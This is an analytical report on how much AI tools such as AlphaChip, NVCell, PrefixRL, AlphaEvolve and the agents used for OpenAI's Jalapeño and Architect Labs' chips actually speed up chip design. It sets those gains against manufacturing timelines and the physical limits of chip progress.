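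The private and public results could both be right. Google's agent practised on TPU blocks, so it may be better at placing the next TPU than at placing an unfamiliar processor. Google would have to release some of its blocks to settle this. *Running the Lighthouse Loop* (2026), a Harvard textbook chapter that uses AlphaChip as an exercise, notes that an audit of the public record cannot reconstruct evidence that was never made public. Mirhoseini herself co-authored *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which calls open datasets and standard benchmarks critical for progress in EDA.

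The time saved is also uncertain. The human experts in the public test placed each design in under 12 hours, far less than the weeks or months that Google DeepMind mentions. Google DeepMind's figure probably includes repeated revisions as engineers change the rest of the chip.

### Nvidia's cell library and adders

Nvidia has relied less on reinforcement learning to place macros. In slides for a DARPA summit, its chief scientist Bill Dally said the best placement quality came from an analytical method, which uses mathematical optimisation to position macros and small cells together. Nvidia's best-known uses of reinforcement learning are for smaller parts.

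A standard cell is a ready-made layout for one small function, such as a logic gate. Each new process node has new geometric rules, so Nvidia has to redo 2,500 to 3,000 cells. Dally said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight people about ten months and now takes one night on a single GPU, according to PC Gamer.

*NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) describes the tool of the same name, which uses simulated annealing to arrange the transistors and a genetic algorithm to propose ways to wire them by combining and altering earlier attempts. A reinforcement-learning agent then adds pieces of metal to fix violations of the foundry's rules. It receives a small penalty for each step and a large reward for reducing violations. After training on one cell, the agent worked on every other cell the researchers tried. A second agent, trained to arrange the transistors, took seconds where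 annealing could take over an hour, but its cells were 1.3% wider on average. Much of NVCell's success therefore comes from older methods.

Ren and colleagues compared NVCell with an existing industrial library of more than 1,000 single-row cells. NVCell produced layouts without rule violations for over 92% of the cells. Of these layouts, 15% were narrower than the library's versions, under 2% were wider and the rest were the same width, so the tool's main benefit is saving time. Even the 15% may slightly overstate its advantage in width, because some of the library's cells were never meant to be as narrow as possible.

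Dally's figures for the saving have changed over the years. In an earlier version reported by Neowin, the work had taken about ten people most of a year. NVCell reduced this to a few days on a couple of GPUs, and people finished the 8% of cells it could not do. Nvidia's *Silicon Express Lanes* also gives a couple of days. These are Nvidia's estimates of its own work, not timed trials, and they exclude the effort of building the tool, but the saving is evidently large.

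The saving is still small compared with a whole chip project. Eight people working for ten months is about 6.7 person-years. Dean says a custom chip takes hundreds of person-years, and if it took 200, the saving would be about 3%. Nvidia also gets this saving only once per process node, however many chips it designs on that node. The schedule might shorten by up to ten months if everyone else had to wait for the cells, but by much less if architects and RTL engineers worked in the meantime.

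Nvidia's other tool, PrefixRL, improves the chip itself by designing adders and similar arithmetic circuits. Its agent adds or removes points in a diagram of how the circuit combines its bits, a program converts the diagram into gates, and a synthesis tool optimises them. The agent's reward is the resulting improvement in area and delay. Unlike AlphaChip, it gets feedback from a synthesised circuit on every move.

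*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) reports that its 64-bit adders took up to 30.2% less area than existing designs with the same delay, and its 32-bit adders up to 16.0% less. Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one produced by a leading commercial EDA tool. These figures fit Dally's remark, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, that such circuits are "20% or 30% better than the human designs", though the 25% is relative to a design made by software, not by people.

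The gain required expensive training, which took over 32,000 GPU-hours for the 64-bit case (more than three and a half years on one GPU), with 256 CPUs per GPU to run the synthesis. Nvidia can spread the training cost over every copy of the circuit it sells.

### AlphaEvolve's circuit

Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite code repeatedly, keeping the versions that score best. In 2025, its developers applied it to an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit to reduce area and power without changing what the circuit did. The baseline was RTL that engineers had already optimised heavily. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming chip.

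However, the synthesis tools that Google runs later in the process independently made the same improvement. The change improved on the original RTL but offered little or no gain over the finished circuit that Google would have made anyway.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) makes the result sound more impressive, quoting Dean as calling the design counterintuitive and efficient enough to go directly into the next TPUs. If he means the same circuit, his description leaves out the synthesis tools. Google DeepMind also says that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for optimising TPU designs. This suggests that engineers have found other uses for it, but Google DeepMind gives no figures for the area, power or time saved in those uses.

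### Agents that write and check RTL

Language models now attempt larger parts of the design process, and researchers have built benchmarks to test them. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites three. CVDP contains problems in RTL design and verification, FIXME tests end-to-end verification, and HWE-Bench tests agents on repairing bugs from real hardware projects. These benchmarks are useful for comparing models but less useful for measuring development time, because you can't infer from a correct answer how long an engineer would have needed for the same task or how long people spent checking the agent's work.

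Nvidia's ChipNeMo, a language model trained further on the company's own design documents and code, has a similar limitation. In 2023 it matched or beat a general-purpose model five times its size on a range of chip-design tasks, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. The comparison was controlled, but the baseline was another language model. Nvidia's junior engineers ask ChipNeMo questions they used to take to senior colleagues, which must save some time.

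The most ambitious test in 2026 covered the whole design process. *Design Conductor* describes an agent that designed a 1.48-gigahertz processor from a 219-word specification. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* compares the processor's performance to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron and notes that the developers checked the design in simulation but did not manufacture it. The result shows that an agent can produce a complete small design from a short specification without human help. It doesn't measure a saving, because no human team worked from the same specification under the same conditions. The Celeron comparison indicates roughly how fast the processor is, but Intel designed the Celeron for a different purpose.

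### From a block to a whole chip

The tools work on very different pieces of a chip, so their percentages are hard to compare directly.

| Tool | Task | Baseline | Result | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Placing macros | Human experts, annealing, commercial placers | Won Google's private test; mostly behind on public designs | Time, by Google's account; effect on quality disputed |
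| NVCell | Laying out standard cells | Existing cell library | 80 person-months cut to one night; 15% of finished cells narrower | Time |
| PrefixRL | Designing adders | Commercial EDA tool | Up to 25% less area at the same delay | Better chip |
| AlphaEvolve | Rewriting a TPU arithmetic circuit | Optimised RTL | Removed bits that synthesis also removed | Little, on this circuit |
| *Design Conductor*'s agent | Specification to complete processor | None | Working design in simulation | Possibly time |

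A gain in one block is a smaller gain for the whole chip. If a block fills a share f of the die and a tool cuts the block's area by a fraction x, the die shrinks by f times x. A 10% cut in a unit that fills 30% of the die saves 3% of the die's area. If designers could turn all of that space into performance, the gain would equal about one month of progress for chips that double in performance every two years.

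Shrinking small circuits can have almost no effect on a chip's total area. Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits, and the example adder that Nvidia shows covers 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 were adders of that size, and each was 25% smaller than the alternative, the total saving would be about 0.14 square millimetres. That is less than 0.02% of the largest die a lithography machine can print (858 square millimetres). The real circuits vary in size, so this is only a rough estimate. They could matter more for speed, because a faster adder on the slowest path lets the whole circuit run at a higher clock rate.

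Improvements in layout also produce smaller improvements in the finished design. In the BlackParrot test, the commercial placer needed 30% less wire than AlphaChip, but the finished design used only 3% less power and 1.4% less cell area. The same happens in software. AlphaEvolve made one important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster on average, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

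Time savings shrink in the same way. If layout takes 20% of a schedule and a tool halves that time, the project finishes at most 10% sooner, and only if nothing else delays it.

### Whether the next tool adds as much

A one-off gain of 3% does not change the growth rate. To raise growth from 41% a year to 100%, engineers would need about a dozen new 3% gains every year. Almost all the comparisons above measure one tool at one time, so they do not show whether that is possible.

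Cell layout provides some evidence of how successive tools compare. Three years after the first NVCell paper, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) added a language model to NVCell and tested it on cells that store data, at a 2-nanometre process node. Cell area fell by up to 19.4%, and the number of layouts without errors rose by 23.5%. These are substantial improvements, but 19.4% is the best case, and the researchers chose a type of cell that earlier tools had struggled with, so a whole library would not necessarily shrink by a further fifth.

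Goldie and colleagues offer better evidence of growing gains. They say that over three TPU generations, Google used AlphaChip for a growing share of the blocks and it outperformed human experts by a growing margin. If that continued, the tool would contribute more to each generation than to the last. However, the claim rests on Google's private data, and three generations are too few to establish a trend.

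Older methods also improve, which reduces an AI tool's advantage. Cheng and colleagues strengthened their annealing program with a 1994 technique that periodically copies the best layouts and discards the rest. The technique lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% with a quarter of the processors. A researcher who had compared a new AI tool with the earlier program would have credited the AI with a gain that the older technique could also provide.

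Gains on the same circuit must also run out. An adder needs some minimum number of gates, and if five successive tools each made it 25% smaller, it would be less than a quarter of its original size. AI tools could still help with larger circuits and other stages of design. They could save the most time in verification. Nvidia already uses AI there, but according to Tom's Hardware it still has to emulate its designs and run experiments to make sure they work.

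## Whole chips designed with AI

A tool can save months on one task without getting the chip finished any sooner, so whole projects are a better guide to development time. The best-documented one is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which the company developed with Broadcom, a supplier of custom chips. Jalapeño is for inference, which means running AI models after they have been trained. OpenAI says its own models helped it finish the design in nine months. Nobody has built the same chip without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from the models.

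### Nine months, 16 months or over three years

In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip it says went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced custom chip. The nine months start with the first RTL code, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho. By then, OpenAI had already hired a team and worked out an architecture.

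In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months, starting from the first hires in mid-2024. They expect most of the chips to arrive in late 2027, more than three years after the project began. The table adds dates from Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) and from OpenAI's slides at the Hot Chips conference in August, described in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

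| Date | Event | Months since hiring began | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring and design work | 0 | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | About 5 | ServeTheHome |
| Early 2025 | First RTL | About 7 | Counted back from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 | Shan and colleagues |
| May 2026 | First chips come back | 22 | Infobae |
| June 2026 | OpenAI announces working engineering samples | 23 | OpenAI |
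| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | 29 | OpenAI |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned output | About 40 | Shan and colleagues |

The nine months are less than a quarter of the time from the first hires to large volumes. Even if all goes to plan, deployment will start about 13 months after tape-out, so the summary at the top of OpenAI's announcement can't be right to give nine months for "design to production". Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026.

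Manufacturing took about as long as usual. The first chips came back six months after tape-out, and fabrication and packaging of an advanced chip normally take 18 to 28 weeks in total. The project also ran behind schedule. In 2025, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the rollout had already slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest.

A second tape-out followed the one in November. Shan and colleagues report that a revised version, B0, was already in the factory in August, with about 25% more performance per watt than the first version, A0. Tom's Hardware suspects that such a large improvement reflects design oversights in A0. If OpenAI deploys B0, the design in its data centres will have taken up to 18 months from first RTL. Other companies' chips usually need a second version too, so this doesn't cancel the saving, but measuring only to the first tape-out makes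 the development time look shorter.

Ho puts the old baseline at 18 months to two years. If that also starts with the first RTL, OpenAI saved 9 to 15 months, and the 40 months would otherwise have been 49 to 55. If chip performance doubles every two years, finishing 9 to 15 months sooner gives a one-off gain of 1.3x to 1.5x. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* makes the saving look larger by comparing the nine months with the two to three years a chip usually takes from concept to tape-out. Jalapeño took about a year from concept to tape-out.

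OpenAI doesn't plan to repeat the sprint every nine months. Ho doubts that it will do such projects back to back, because the underlying technologies won't be ready and a chip only 2% better wouldn't justify replacing a fleet. HotHardware reports that the next version is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. The rest of the industry already releases chips about once a year, so the release interval, which sets the growth rate, may hardly change.

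### What the models did

The team averaged fewer than 100 people, according to Infobae. OpenAI designed the system, and Broadcom worked mainly on physical design and manufacturing. A hundred people for 16 months is 133 person-years. That is low compared with the "hundreds" Dean gives for a custom chip, but the figure excludes Broadcom's engineers.

OpenAI's engineers wrote parts of the design in XLS, an open-source system from Google that turns code resembling ordinary software into Verilog, a standard language for RTL. Language models are good at software, so engineers could ask them to write or change a part of the chip and then check the result. Faster checks let the team keep revising, and ServeTheHome reports that the team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL.

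According to Infobae, the team began with models such as o3 and ended with internal ones that could work directly in Verilog. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came before tape-out. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the work with AI began in November 2025, but Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to that same month, so he may have misspoken about the year. In any case, the models that helped design the chip were at least a year older than today's, and a project that started now might gain more from AI.

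OpenAI gave five figures for circuits that AI helped to improve, each compared with a human baseline. Tom's Hardware lists them:

| Part of the chip | Gain credited to AI |
|---|---|
| Multiplier for 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 56% |
| Dot-product block for 4-bit numbers | 21% |
| Accumulator for 32-bit numbers | 10% |
| Matrix units | 10% less area |
| SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once | 8% less area |

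The first three figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't state whether they refer to power, speed, area or some mixture. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI didn't give the exact voltage and temperature conditions, though it said the new blocks were also faster and used less power than the initial ones. The initial blocks may have been early drafts, which are easier to improve on than circuits that experts have finished.

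The gains are smaller for larger parts of the chip. If matrix units fill 30% of the die and SIMD units 10%, the two area savings free 3.8% of it, equivalent to at most a little over a month of ordinary progress. The team could probably use most of that space. Jalapeño's compute die is already as large as a lithography machine can print, so the team couldn't have enlarged it to fit more arithmetic. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that the smaller circuits let the company add computing performance without delaying the schedule.

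AI may have helped more after the chips came back from the factory. Engineers had to write kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation of an AI model on the chip. In one test of a kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to each other, OpenAI's models raised performance from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours, according to Infobae. The starting point was so low that almost any competent work would have multiplied it many times, so a comparison with human work is more informative. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those OpenAI's experts had written. Within two months, the team also had three models running well that weren't in the original production plan.

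This shortens a stage that earlier design automation barely affected, and it makes chips faster after a company has bought them. But it can't bring forward most of Jalapeño's production, which depends on the factory.

### How good the chip is

OpenAI tested Jalapeño against two Nvidia Blackwell systems on InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. OpenAI divided each chip's output by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying those results by the same ratings gives the output per chip in the last column.

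| AI model | Compared with | Peak output per watt | Response time | Peak output per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9x | 1.7x shorter | 1.1x |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7x | 3.6x shorter | 0.83x |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5x | 3.4x shorter | 0.77x |

On the two larger models, one Jalapeño does less work at peak than one GB300, but it is more efficient because its power rating is half as high. That suits OpenAI, which has more trouble getting electricity than chips, according to Shan and colleagues. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in these tests, so its actual efficiency advantage could be larger, unless the Nvidia chips also stayed well below their ratings.

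Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but all the numbers came from OpenAI. They didn't run their full suite, and they had no results for AgentX, a harder test that uses long conversations and is closer to real use. The three AI models are also not the newest.

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair", because Jalapeño's real competitor is Nvidia's newer Rubin, which uses the same generation of memory and has started to ship. Even so, Jalapeño beat Rubin's best public results on output per megawatt. The two were about equal on output per dollar, partly because Broadcom's profit margins are lower than Nvidia's. Rubin also had the help of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words and the large one checks them in a single pass. They think speculative decoding could make Jalapeño three to five times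 cheaper per word.

These results make it unlikely that OpenAI developed its chip quickly by settling for a poor one. They don't measure what AI contributed to the chip's performance, because its architecture, memory and manufacturing process all differ from Blackwell's.

### Other reasons for the speed

Several things besides AI could explain a nine-month design:

- Broadcom has a lot of experience with custom chips and handled much of the physical design. OpenAI itself lists Broadcom's expertise among its reasons for the speed.
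- OpenAI spent heavily. Money can pay for more simulation, more emulators and priority at the factory.
- The team had no older products to stay compatible with. Shan and colleagues think this may have helped. Ho presents it as a handicap, since there was no existing code to build on.
- The engineers were unusually good, as both Ho and Shan and colleagues stress.
- Ho says the team made "pragmatic trade-offs" and avoided difficult techniques such as stacking chips on top of each other.

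Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design. But they also write that OpenAI's money, sensible choices and talented team make the result unsurprising, which weakens that inference. They give one good argument that money isn't the whole explanation, which is that Meta and Microsoft, by their account, have worked on AI chips for much longer and achieved less.

AI probably saved OpenAI some months, mostly in writing and checking RTL, where the tools are strongest. Ho promises only that future chips will be developed faster than they would be without AI, not that they will take nine months. If AI accounts for a third of the 9 to 15 months saved, the one-off gain from earlier completion falls to between 1.09x and 1.16x.

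Isolating AI's effect on development time would require two equally experienced teams to design a chip from the same specification, for the same process node, with the same budget and physical design partner. Only one team would use AI models. Both would measure the time from the first RTL to a version fit for production, so that neither could appear faster by taping out early and fixing faults later. A leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million, so nobody is likely to pay for the duplicate, and a single pair of teams could still differ by luck.

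A cheaper test would randomly assign the blocks of one chip to engineers with and without AI, then record each block's engineering hours, elapsed days and quality after the final checks. This would measure the time saved per block. It would show less about the whole schedule, because the chip can't tape out until its slowest block is finished.

Broadcom could also compare its projects for customers that use AI heavily with those for customers that don't. It would also help to compare AMD's schedules before and after adopting the approach OpenAI used for Jalapeño. AMD is an established chip company with experienced engineers and existing designs, so neither Broadcom's involvement nor a clean start could explain a shorter schedule there. OpenAI reported on 18 November that it was getting significant gains on AMD hardware with this approach.

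### Redwood and Frostbite

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, gives AI a much larger role. In August it presented Redwood, an inference chip for robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company says its AI then produced the RTL, the tests, the firmware and the kernels in under two weeks. When the specification changed, a new version was running in less than 48 hours, according to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026).

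Redwood runs only on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It has not taped out. The two weeks therefore exclude physical design and manufacturing, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's nine months.

The performance claims are based on a projection. Redwood ran a small language model on the FPGA at 250 megahertz and produced 12.1 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, produced 28 at 1,020 megahertz. Architect Labs projects that if Samsung made the chip on an 8-nanometre-class process, it would produce 49 tokens per second at roughly half the Jetson's power, or 1.75 times its speed and 3.4 times its performance per watt.

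The 49 tokens per second is almost exactly the FPGA result scaled up to the Jetson's clock speed (12.1 × 1,020/250). That assumes the finished layout can run about four times as fast as the FPGA and that memory can supply data fast enough. The layout may not reach that speed. Frostbite, the company's next design, a general-purpose processor announced in November, reached 800 megahertz after synthesis but only 500 in the final layout. If Redwood lost the same fraction of its clock speed, it would produce about 31 tokens per second, barely more than the Jetson.

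Verification is another gap. The developers report 95% coverage for every block and no errors in the first version they moved from simulation to the FPGA, which is impressive for a two-week project. But the last few per cent of coverage usually take the longest to reach, and an error missed before fabrication could mean revising the chip and manufacturing it again.

Architect Labs also ran a language model on Redwood and had it look for improvements to its own operations on the chip. The model found several, in both the kernels and the circuit timing. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement. It is a small example of the loop in which AI improves chips and better chips improve AI, limited to one pass with no measured effect on the next.

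Frostbite goes further than Redwood, because Architect Labs says its AI also chose the architecture. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, the agents tested ideas on a software model that ran about 200 times faster than RTL simulation, built the promising ones into the circuit, and measured the power. They kept 37 of 58 ideas. Across 25 programs, the simulated design delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. The figure was 6.02 for the ten programs used for tuning and 3.83 for the other fifteen, so some of the advantage came from tuning. Architect Labs says that for legal reasons it can't name the conventional core, which makes the comparison hard to check.

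The agents could evidently explore an architecture, though the company's staff chose the programs it had to run well. AI had a wider role here than on Jalapeño, whose architecture OpenAI has not credited to AI.

### What the tool sellers claim

AI can now produce small designs very quickly. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the agent described in *Design Conductor* designed its processor in 12 hours. The agent used an academic kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, so a company would have to redo the layout with a real foundry's rules before manufacturing the chip.

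Cadence and Nvidia say AI agents have cut verification loops from five weeks to under a day, the boldest claim about large designs. That would be at least a 35-fold speedup of one of the slowest parts of a project. If verification takes half of a one-to-two-year design phase, eliminating it would save 6 to 12 months. A faster loop saves less, because engineers still have to decide what to test and some verification work happens outside the loop. Ho also says that OpenAI had to use the standard EDA checks before tape-out, since there is no real alternative today.

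Cognichip aims to cut chip design time from months to days. Its product writes RTL from a specification, checks it, and updates it when the architecture changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. The company says it has more than 40 customer engagements, including projects at the chip makers Renesas and SiTime. An engagement can be anything from a trial to a finished product, so the number is better evidence of interest than of results. Ricursive says it aims to create a feedback loop between AI and chips, but that aim isn't evidence that the loop works.

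Nearly all these claims come from companies with something to sell:

| Claim | What exists | Interest of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño: nine months from first RTL to tape-out | Working samples that outsiders have seen | OpenAI sells AI models and may sell design tools |
| Redwood: prototype in under two weeks | FPGA version | Architect Labs sells chip design |
| Frostbite: 4.59x performance per watt | Simulation | Architect Labs sells chip design |
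| Verification loops cut from five weeks to under a day | Tools in use | Cadence sells the tools, and Nvidia sells processors that run AI |
| Cognichip: months to days | Customer projects | Cognichip sells the tools |
| Ricursive: chips and AI that improve each other | A stated aim | Ricursive needs investors and customers |

Jalapeño is the only one of these chips that has been fabricated, and it also has the smallest proportional saving. These facts are probably related, because designing a chip for manufacturing includes all the work that a prototype can skip.

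### Many cheap, specialised chips

Architect Labs expects cheap design to matter mainly because it would let companies build many more kinds of chip. In ETN's *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?*, the company argues that robots, vehicles, factories and AI models would all run better on chips made for them, but that design is slow, expensive and dependent on a few experts. The company wants a "designless" industry, in which customers order a custom chip without designing it, much as foundries let companies sell chips without owning a factory. ETN is sceptical of parts of this, especially the promise of provably correct designs, and notes that AI would still have to work through the existing EDA tools.

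If AI made chip projects much cheaper, many more uses could plausibly justify their own chip. Suppose a specialised chip saves its owner $3,000 over its lifetime compared with a general-purpose one. At $400 million per project, the owner needs about 133,000 chips to break even. If AI cut all costs by 90% except the $30 million for masks, the project would cost $67 million and break even at about 22,000 chips. Even if design were free, the owner would need 10,000 chips to recover the cost of the masks alone, so very small uses would still not justify a chip on an advanced process.

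Specialising chips for a particular use brings a mostly one-off gain. A robot maker that moves to its own chip may get three times the performance per watt that year, but it can't get that gain again with its next chip. If gradual moves to specialised chips doubled average performance across all uses over eight years, growth would be about 54% a year instead of 41% during that period, and would then fall back.

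Two things could make the effect last longer. AI models keep changing, and a company that can revise a chip in days could keep fitting its hardware to them. This would mostly preserve the gain from specialisation, which would otherwise shrink as the models changed. Engineers could also test more designs and might find ideas that improve all chips. However, growth would stay faster only if the amount of research also kept growing faster.

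OpenAI's design choice is evidence against very specialised chips. It built Jalapeño to run many kinds of AI model and to handle all stages of inference. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI argues that the mix of work keeps shifting, so a fleet of different specialised chips would leave some idle while still drawing power. Making chips cheaper to design wouldn't solve this problem. Specialised chips therefore seem most promising where the task stays the same for years, as in a sensor or a robot's motor controller, and less so in the data centres where most AI runs.

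## Manufacturing, physical limits and other steps outside chip design

A company that designs a chip in days still has to wait for a factory to make it, using a process that took years to develop. The chip's performance also depends on memory, packaging and changes such as shorter number formats, and designers have already got nearly all the gains they can from some of these changes. AI design tools can do little about most of this, though AI may help manufacturers too.

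### How much time faster design can save

Computer architects use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program becomes when they speed up only part of it. The same law works for chip projects. If design takes a share p of the schedule and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a chip takes 36 months from concept to volume production and design takes 18 of them, so p is 0.5.

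| Speed of design | Design | Everything else | Total | Speed of whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 1x |
| 2x | 9 months | 18 months | 27 months | 1.33x |
| 3x | 6 months | 18 months | 24 months | 1.5x |
| 10x | 1.8 months | 18 months | 19.8 months | 1.8x |
| Instant | 0 | 18 months | 18 months | 2x |

If design takes 18 months of a 36-month chip project, halving the design time saves nine months. Eliminating it entirely would save 18 months, so better design tools can make the project at most twice as fast.

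An even split between design and later steps seems reasonable for an advanced chip. Tape-out to production takes 9–12 months, and raising yield and volume takes about 24 weeks, for a total of 14 to 18 months if the two don't overlap. OpenAI faces a longer wait of about two years between Jalapeño's first tape-out and most of its chips. The limit on the speedup depends heavily on where the schedule ends. If it ends when production starts, design can take up to three-quarters of the time, and at that share instant design would make the project four times as fast.

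Some engineers expect a bigger change. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen (2026) predicts that development will take a third of today's time, and that many advanced chips will need only 6 to 9 months. Chen, a senior architect at the AI chip designer Tenstorrent, reports that design problems that used to take weeks, or even a full quarter, now often take days. This is useful first-hand evidence, but he gives no figures for whole projects. If AI cut only the design phase to a third, the 36-month project would take 24 months, not 12. Chen also expects faster teams to run into production limits sooner.

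Amdahl's law also treats the later stages as unchanged by faster design, so it may understate the value of better verification. A respin of a 2-nanometre chip adds about four months in the factory. An AI tool that finds a serious error before tape-out could save more time than one that halves a four-month layout.

### Factories, packages and new processes

A 2-nanometre wafer typically takes about 120 days to go through a fab, or chip factory (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). It spends most of that time waiting for machines, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. A fab could shorten the queues by keeping spare machines, but the machines are so expensive that owners want them busy.

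Newer manufacturing processes take longer because they have more steps. SemiAnalysis reports that wafers took about three months to make on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and much longer on its 3-nanometre process, which needs 30 to 35 exposures with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Ten EUV machines, at $150 million each, could expose only about 15,000 of these wafers a month.

Even if a priority lot delivers the first chips in 8 to 12 weeks, testing them, fixing faults and making the first production wafers take roughly another 6 to 10 months.

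These times assume that the process and the fab already exist. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that customers need two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully. TSMC (2026) puts the whole sequence, from developing a process to making chips in volume, at five to seven years.

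| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a 2-nanometre wafer | About 120 days | van Gerven |
| Making a finished chip, including packaging | Up to 26 weeks | EMSNow |
| Trial ("risk") production of a new process before volume production | About 1 year | SemiAnalysis |
| Learning to use a new process fully | 2–3 years | TSMC |
| Building a fab | 2–3 years | TSMC |
| Bringing the fab up to full production | 1–2 more years | TSMC |
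| Developing a process, building capacity and reaching high volume | 5–7 years | TSMC |

Faster chip design can't make a new manufacturing process available sooner. In July 2026, customers were already taping out designs for A14, TSMC's next major process, ahead of schedule (probably test chips at this stage), but volume production was still due in 2028. Better tools could give those customers a one-off gain by letting them start designing later and use more recent knowledge.

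New processes also arrive less often, and each brings a smaller improvement. The 3-nanometre process entered production in late 2022, after TSMC missed its usual two-year cycle, SemiAnalysis reports. The 2-nanometre process followed in late 2025. TSMC's A14 process will fit close to 20% more transistors into the same area than the 2-nanometre process does. That is a gain of less than 10% a year, compared with 41% a year in the 1990s. A14 will also use 25–30% less power at the same speed, which raises performance per watt by 33–43%. Intel's 18A process improved performance per watt by 15% over Intel 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

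Capacity is the more immediate problem. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging lines were so full that they limited his customers' growth. In January, cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck. While wafers are scarce, AI tools that improve circuits may do more for the supply of computing than tools that save time. Finishing a design sooner doesn't produce more computing power, but if engineers fit the same performance into 10% less area, each wafer yields about 11% more chips.

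### Where past gains came from

New manufacturing processes contributed little to the recent progress of AI chips. The peak inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X to 20,000 trillion for the B200. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) divides this rise among five sources. An earlier version of this breakdown, in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), stops at the previous generation, the H100. Because the gains multiply, the last column expresses each one as a number of doublings.

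| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 32x | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x | 30% |
| Process (28 to 4 nanometres) | 2.5x | 3x | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x | 8% |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2x | 8% |
| All together | 1,000x | 4,800x | 100% |

These figures slightly overstate the newer chips' performance, because a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. Dally puts the gain in efficiency at 1,250-fold, which implies that the B200 also draws about four times as much power as the K20X.

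In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a talk posted in June, Dally (2026) explains how each source works. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the energy to about a quarter. Complex instructions help because a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode each instruction, but only 1.5 to do a single multiplication and addition. Nvidia's tensor cores do 128 operations per instruction, so they incur that overhead once instead of 64 times. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, which is possible when developers force two of every four weights in a neural network to zero.

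The gain from moving from a 28-nanometre to a 4-nanometre process is smaller than the names suggest, because the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three rather than by a factor of seven.

### Which gains engineers can repeat

Nvidia has halved its number format three times, from 32 bits to 4, and only two more halvings remain before it reaches a single bit. Dally thinks chips can go well below four bits, and that coding can bring the average below one bit per number, but he says the easy steps have been taken. To keep the 4-bit format accurate, Nvidia already gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale and cuts off extreme values, which makes four bits almost as good as six. Further steps will depend on how much imprecision AI models tolerate and on similar mathematical ideas. Faster layout tools won't produce those ideas, although an AI system might find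 them.

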